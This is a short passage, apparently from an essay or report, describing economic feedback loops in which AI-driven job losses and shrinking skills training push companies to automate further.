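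Job losses could also push companies to automate further. If a tenth of American wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, households would lose income worth about 6% of GDP. Shops and restaurants would sell less, and some would cut costs by replacing more of their staff with AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe another loop, in which people stop training for work they expect AI to take over, and companies stop paying for the training. The resulting shortage of skilled people gives employers another reason to buy AI, possibly before it does the work well.
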